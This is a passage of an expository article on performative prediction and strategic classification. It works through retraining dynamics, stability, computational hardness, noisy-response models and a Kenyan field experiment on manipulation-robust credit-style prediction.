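The stable signal f* does not depend on the model, and might represent the video's quality. α is its weight and b is the strength of the feedback. (Hardt writes β for b.) The platform retrains with squared loss plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which discourages large predictions. Each round then gives

f_{t+1} = (αf* + b f_t)/(1 + δ)

With a weak signal (α = 0.1), strong feedback (b = 2) and no penalty, a platform that starts from zero gets 0.1f*, 0.3f*, 0.7f*, 1.5f*, growing without limit. Any bias in the first model that is unrelated to f* doubles every round. With a penalty of δ = 3, the sequence is 0.025f*, 0.0375f*, 0.04375f*, approaching 0.05f*, and an initial bias halves every round. The platform ends up ranking videos by quality, even though its own influence has twenty times the weight of the signal.

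The final predictions are far too low. When the platform deploys 0.05f*, the average watch time is 0.1f* + 2 × 0.05f* = 0.2f*, four times the forecast. The model is therefore stable only for the penalised loss. The stable model for the original loss is −0.1f*, because 0.1f* + 2 × (−0.1f*) = −0.1f*. Its predictions are correct on average, but it ranks the videos in reverse order. Retraining without the penalty moves away from this model unless it starts exactly there, in which case the platform would see no reason in its data to change the model.

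When only the ranking matters, the platform can drop the penalty and rescale the predictor to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proved that this recovers the direction of f* for any positive feedback, unless the predictor starts exactly opposite to f*. Convergence can be slow. At the guaranteed rate, with α = 0.1 and b = 2, it takes about 14 rounds to halve the error, measured by the tangent of half the angle between the predictor and f*.

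The good ranking depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Suppose one video has quality 1 and feedback strength 1, and another has quality 0.8 and feedback strength 3. With the same α and δ, retraining converges to 0.1/(4 − 1) ≈ 0.033 for the better video and 0.08/(4 − 3) = 0.08 for the worse one. Hardt's analysis covers such cases and still proves convergence, but the limit need not preserve the order of f*. The mathematics also doesn't require f* to measure quality, so a misleading thumbnail that attracts viewers wherever it appears would count as a stable signal too.

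Hardt also found a way to measure the feedback by comparing successive retrained models. In the coin example, the first three models are 0, 0.2 and 0.24. The second change is a fifth of the first, so the feedback is 0.2. Retraining from 0 gives 0.2, so the part of the update that does not depend on the model is also 0.2. The lender can then calculate the stable model, 0.25, without waiting for retraining to converge. Given the example's formula for the optimum, the lender can also calculate the optimal model, 1/3, without having deployed it. Lucas hoped to learn the response to new policies from a record of past policy changes in much the same way. The lender's calculation works because the response is linear and the same in every round. Hardt notes that if the signal or the feedback drifts, the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates the feedback.

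### Randomised models and the difficulty of finding a single one

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, released in February 2026, Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo make no assumption about the response at all. They obtain a general result by changing what has to be stable. Instead of one model, they consider a mixture μ, from which the modeller draws a model at random for each use. The mixture is stable if no single model θ′ would have a lower expected loss on the data that the mixture produces:

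average of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ average of Risk(θ′, D(θ)), for every θ′, with θ drawn from μ

The result applies to no-regret algorithms, a standard family of methods for learning from data that arrive in rounds. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. The algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that an equal mixture of all the models such an algorithm has deployed is stable, up to an error equal to the average regret. No-regret guarantees hold even when an opponent sees each model before choosing the data, so they also hold when a population responds to the model.

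Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest round, has no regret when the loss is strongly convex. In the alternating example it produces the forecasts 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, which approach 1/2. The outcome is 0 in about half the rounds and 1 in the rest, and no fixed forecast does better than 1/2 on such data. Here the mixture also approaches the lowest possible performative risk, but that is not true in general. Checking stability, for a mixture as for a single model, means evaluating θ′ on data that other models produced, which is the comparison Lucas objected to.

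Finding a single stable model can be computationally hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a model that is stable up to a small tolerance τ is PPAD-complete, even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. A model is stable in this sense if, judging by the gradient on its own data, moving to any other permitted model would bring an improvement of at most τ. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Its hardest problems include finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for them.

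For a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases appear with εβ/γ no higher than about 1.07, even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that any method that learns about the response only by retraining on each deployed model's data needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Efficient algorithms exist for values still closer to 1, so the problem becomes hard abruptly, just beyond the range that the 2020 theorem covers.

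This is consistent with Hardt's result, although both allow linear feedback. The hard cases confine every parameter to a fixed range, and the difficulty is working out which parameters end up at their limits. Hardt's predictors have no such limits, so a stable model is the solution of a linear equation. Anagnostides and colleagues warn against using a heavier penalty to force εβ/γ below 1, because it can remove the meaningful equilibria. In the video example, the penalty instead replaced an equilibrium that ranked everything backwards with a useful one, but the platform could know that only by assuming a form for the response.

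## Strategic classification: deriving the response from people's incentives

The platform in the video example could tell a useful penalty from a harmful one only by assuming how its audience responds. Strategic classification instead derives the response from the incentives of people who know the rule and can change their features, at a cost, to get a better result.

Hardt and colleagues described the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which accepts (f = 1) or rejects (f = −1) people on the basis of their features. Contestant has features x and a true label h(x), also 1 or −1, which Jury wants the verdict to match. Knowing f, Contestant chooses new features x′ to maximise

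f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant moves only if some acceptable x′ costs less than 2, and then picks the cheapest. Jury's score is the share of people for whom f(x′) = h(x).

Suppose a school wants to admit applicants whose true test score is above 60. Admission is worth 2 to each applicant, and coaching can raise anyone's score at a cost of 0.1 per point without teaching them anything else, so applicants will pay for coaching only if they need fewer than 20 extra points. If the school publishes a cutoff of 60, everyone with a true score above 40 will get in. If it publishes a cutoff of 80, only applicants with a true score above 60 will get in, as the school wanted. But an applicant with a true score of 65 will have to pay 1.5 for coaching, even though they were already qualified.

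### When Jury can find the best rule

The school's problem is easy because it has one feature and one price. Hardt and colleagues found that many features need not make it harder, as long as the cost is separable:

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same price list. Moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and moving back costs nothing. Contestant will aim for the cheapest member of whatever set of people Jury accepts, so that member's price alone determines who can afford to get in. Jury can therefore restrict itself to rules that accept everyone whose c₂ is at least some cutoff t. The algorithm tries the relevant cutoffs on labelled examples, counts the errors that would remain after everyone has responded, and keeps the cutoff with the fewest.

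The algorithm runs quickly even when the true label is so complicated that ordinary learning would be intractable. But it is guaranteed only to come close to the best score that any published rule could achieve, and that score may be poor. If the label depends mainly on features that people can freely change, no published rule will recover it.

For arbitrary costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, even if Jury knows everyone's true label. Their proof uses populations in which every change costs either 1.5, which makes it worthwhile, or 2.5, which does not. Accepting one profile then also lets in everyone who can change to it at a cost of 1.5, and choosing which profiles to accept becomes a logic puzzle that no known algorithm solves efficiently. The margin of error in this result shrinks as the population grows, so a fast method accurate to within,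 say, one per cent could still exist.

They also tried their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They used 15 of the 60 available features and set the costs by judgement. Deleting a link is easy but defeats the purpose of the spam, so the researchers made removing links ten times as costly as adding words. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one (a linear support vector machine) even when there was only a little gaming, and even when they trained it on the wrong costs. A mixture of the two classifiers often did better still. Although the spam was real, the researchers calculated the spammers' responses from a cost formula, so the test provides little evidence of how spammers would actually react.

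### From individual responses to a distribution map

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which D(θ) is the distribution of features and labels after everyone in the original population has responded to the classifier θ. Jury evaluates each classifier on the data that would result from using it, so Jury's best classifier is the performatively optimal one.

In the game, the map D(θ) follows from people's payoffs and costs, whereas Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues postulated it. Anyone who knows these payoffs and costs can calculate the response to a rule that nobody has tried. Economists who turned to microfoundations after the Lucas critique hoped to do the same. Jagadeesan and colleagues use "standard microfoundations" to mean the assumption that people know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly.

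The game covers only some of the effects that D(θ) can describe, because Contestant's label never changes. An applicant who studied hard enough to become qualified would still count as unqualified. The model also cannot represent a borrower who defaults because a bad score raised their interest rate. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that if individuals may behave in any way, their responses can produce essentially any distribution map that leaves the overall share of each label unchanged.

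### Do people respond so precisely?

Jagadeesan and colleagues first object to standard microfoundations on empirical grounds. A perfect responder either moves exactly to the cutoff or does not move, so the school should see a cluster of applicants at 80 and none between 60 and 80. Letting costs differ between people does not remove this gap, because anyone just below the cutoff would still find it worth moving up.

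Real data rarely look like this. The distribution of a set of American credit scores from 2003 was smooth through 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but only until reforms in 2012 stopped teachers from raising their own students' marks over it. Unlike the students, the teachers knew the rule and fully controlled the result, as the theory assumes. Lenders also use other information and different cutoffs, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge. And a smooth distribution could mean that few people manipulate their scores, so this evidence counts more against perfect precision than against gaming.

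Their second objection is that no stable model exists once some people do not respond. In the school example, suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the school retrains by choosing the cutoff with the fewest errors on the latest scores. The cutoff starts at 60. The applicants who have paid to reach it are all unqualified, so the school raises it slightly each time it retrains. At 70, half of the applicants at the cutoff are qualified, so the school no longer gains by raising it and the cutoff is stable.

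Suppose that one applicant in ten never seeks coaching. As the cutoff rises, the school's data include more and more qualified applicants whom it rejects for scoring between 60 and the cutoff. Once the cutoff reaches about 69.5, the school can reduce its errors by going back to 60, and the cutoff starts rising again, so no cutoff is stable. The optimal cutoff is still 80, where the only errors are the 2% of applicants who are qualified, score below 80 and never seek coaching. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved the general result that, for cutoff rules with one feature, any fraction of randomly chosen non-responders, however small, eliminates the stable points.

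A limit on sensitivity would not prevent this. Moving the school's cutoff by one point already moves scores by at most about 0.4 points on average. But the convergence theorem for retraining also applies only if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and a count of errors is not smooth or strongly convex.

The third objection concerns social burden, the average amount that a qualified person must spend to get a positive result. At the school's cutoff of 80, qualified applicants spend 0.5 on average, whereas at 60 they would spend nothing. Jagadeesan and colleagues compared a broad class of models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and lowering the cutoff never hurts anyone. Under mild assumptions, standard microfoundations lead to the highest optimal cutoff in the class, and so to the greatest burden. They conclude that a decision-maker should not pick the most harmful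 of several plausible models. This is a good reason not to use the standard model by default when nobody has measured the response, though it does not show that the model is false.

Their alternative, the noisy-response model, assumes that each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule:

perceived rule = θ + η, with η drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

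With the school's cutoff at 80, an applicant at 70 who believes the cutoff is 77 will raise their score to 77 and be rejected. One who believes it is 84 will reach 84, at a cost of 1.4, and be accepted. An applicant at 62 who believes it is 83 will give up, because the change would cost 2.1. These mistaken beliefs fill the gap in scores just below the cutoff and spread out the cluster at it. The response then changes gradually with θ, and a locally stable classifier exists even if some people never respond. Locally stable means that the error count is level or at a minimum with respect to small changes in the rule. In simulations, more noise in people's beliefs also lowered the optimal cutoff and the social burden.

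The noise allows for a difference between the rule and what people believe it to be. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating σ by asking people how they perceive the rule, which would let a decision-maker predict D(θ) without exposing anyone to a trial model. They leave the source of the noise open, since it could also come from people's imperfect control over their own features.

### Measuring the costs in Kenya

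All these models need a cost function, which Hardt and colleagues set by judgement. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, estimated one from a field experiment and described the result as "a machine learning interpretation of Lucas (1976)". They installed an app on the smartphones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. The app recorded calls, texts and other activity, the kind of data Kenyan lenders use to score applicants for small loans. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

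If a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and moving from the natural level x to x′ costs ½c(x′ − x)², the best response is

x′ = x + β/c

The simulated borrowers in Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' retraining experiment followed the same formula, with c = 1/ε for each feature they could change. Sensitivity in this case is the inverse of the manipulation cost, so the experiment in Kenya measured a quantity that the simulation had assumed.

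In the first stage, Björkegren and colleagues assigned incentives at random. One participant might earn 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, another might earn a different amount for every text sent, and some earned nothing extra. The estimated costs imply that a typical person would send about 29 more texts a week if paid one cent per text, but make only about two more calls a week if paid one cent per outgoing call. Incoming messages were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as the variability of someone's texting, were harder to manipulate than simple counts. Responses were roughly proportional to the incentive, as the formula predicts, but weaker when the rule penalised a behaviour.

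Lowering the intercept and leaving the weights alone, like raising the school's cutoff, would be enough if everyone shifted by the same amount. But participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th, so a rule that rewards texting partly measures this ability. Björkegren and colleagues therefore chose the weights with the lowest expected error after manipulation. To identify people with high incomes, a standard regression (LASSO, which penalises large weights) added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule reduced the weight on calls only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.54, but cut the weight on texts from 0.40 to 0.11 and moved some of it to evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

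In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some saw the exact formula and had a calculator to try it out, while others learned only which characteristic the app was guessing. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars across all the characteristics the app guessed.

| Rule | Ordinary behaviour, no incentives | Deployed, formula secret | Deployed, formula public: predicted | Deployed, formula public: actual |
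|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 3.78 | 7.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust | 3.74 | 3.71 | 4.02 | 4.13 |

The standard rule was slightly more accurate on ordinary behaviour, so a test on old data would have favoured it. Publishing its formula increased its error by 23%. The robust rule's error when public was 9.3% higher than the standard rule's when secret, and about 11% higher than its own when secret. The exact sizes are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 percentage points on the 23% and 4.2 on the 9.3%. When both formulas were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

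The figures also differ between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the 2020 version, gave 23% for standard rules and about 8% for robust ones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported 17% and 6%. The robust rules lost less in every version, but the gap may not be typical. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, and that these may not be representative. Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence.

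The predicted errors come closest to the test that Lucas had in mind, because the researchers estimated costs under simple incentives and used them to predict behaviour under rules that had never been in force. The model correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better, and its estimate of that rule's error was off by only 11 cents. But it greatly overstated the damage to the standard rule, which was easier to game. Its estimate there was off by more than three dollars, while assuming that nobody would respond would have been off by about one dollar.

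Participants' beliefs about the rule also affected their behaviour. When they saw the formula, about three quarters of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, though few of these estimates were individually significant. When they did not see it, only 38.5% of the changes went in that direction. The noisy-response model does not easily explain this lower figure, because people whose perceptions scatter around the true rule should still move in the rewarded direction on average. Without the formula, participants seem to have had mistaken ideas about how high earners use their phones.

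Björkegren and colleagues also compared their method with retraining, in a simulated population where manipulation was especially damaging. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next round raised it back to 4,200. The rules were still alternating after a thousand rounds, although each one fitted the previous round's data. The robust rule, which was built using the distribution of manipulation costs but not each person's costs, had an error of about 7 from the start.
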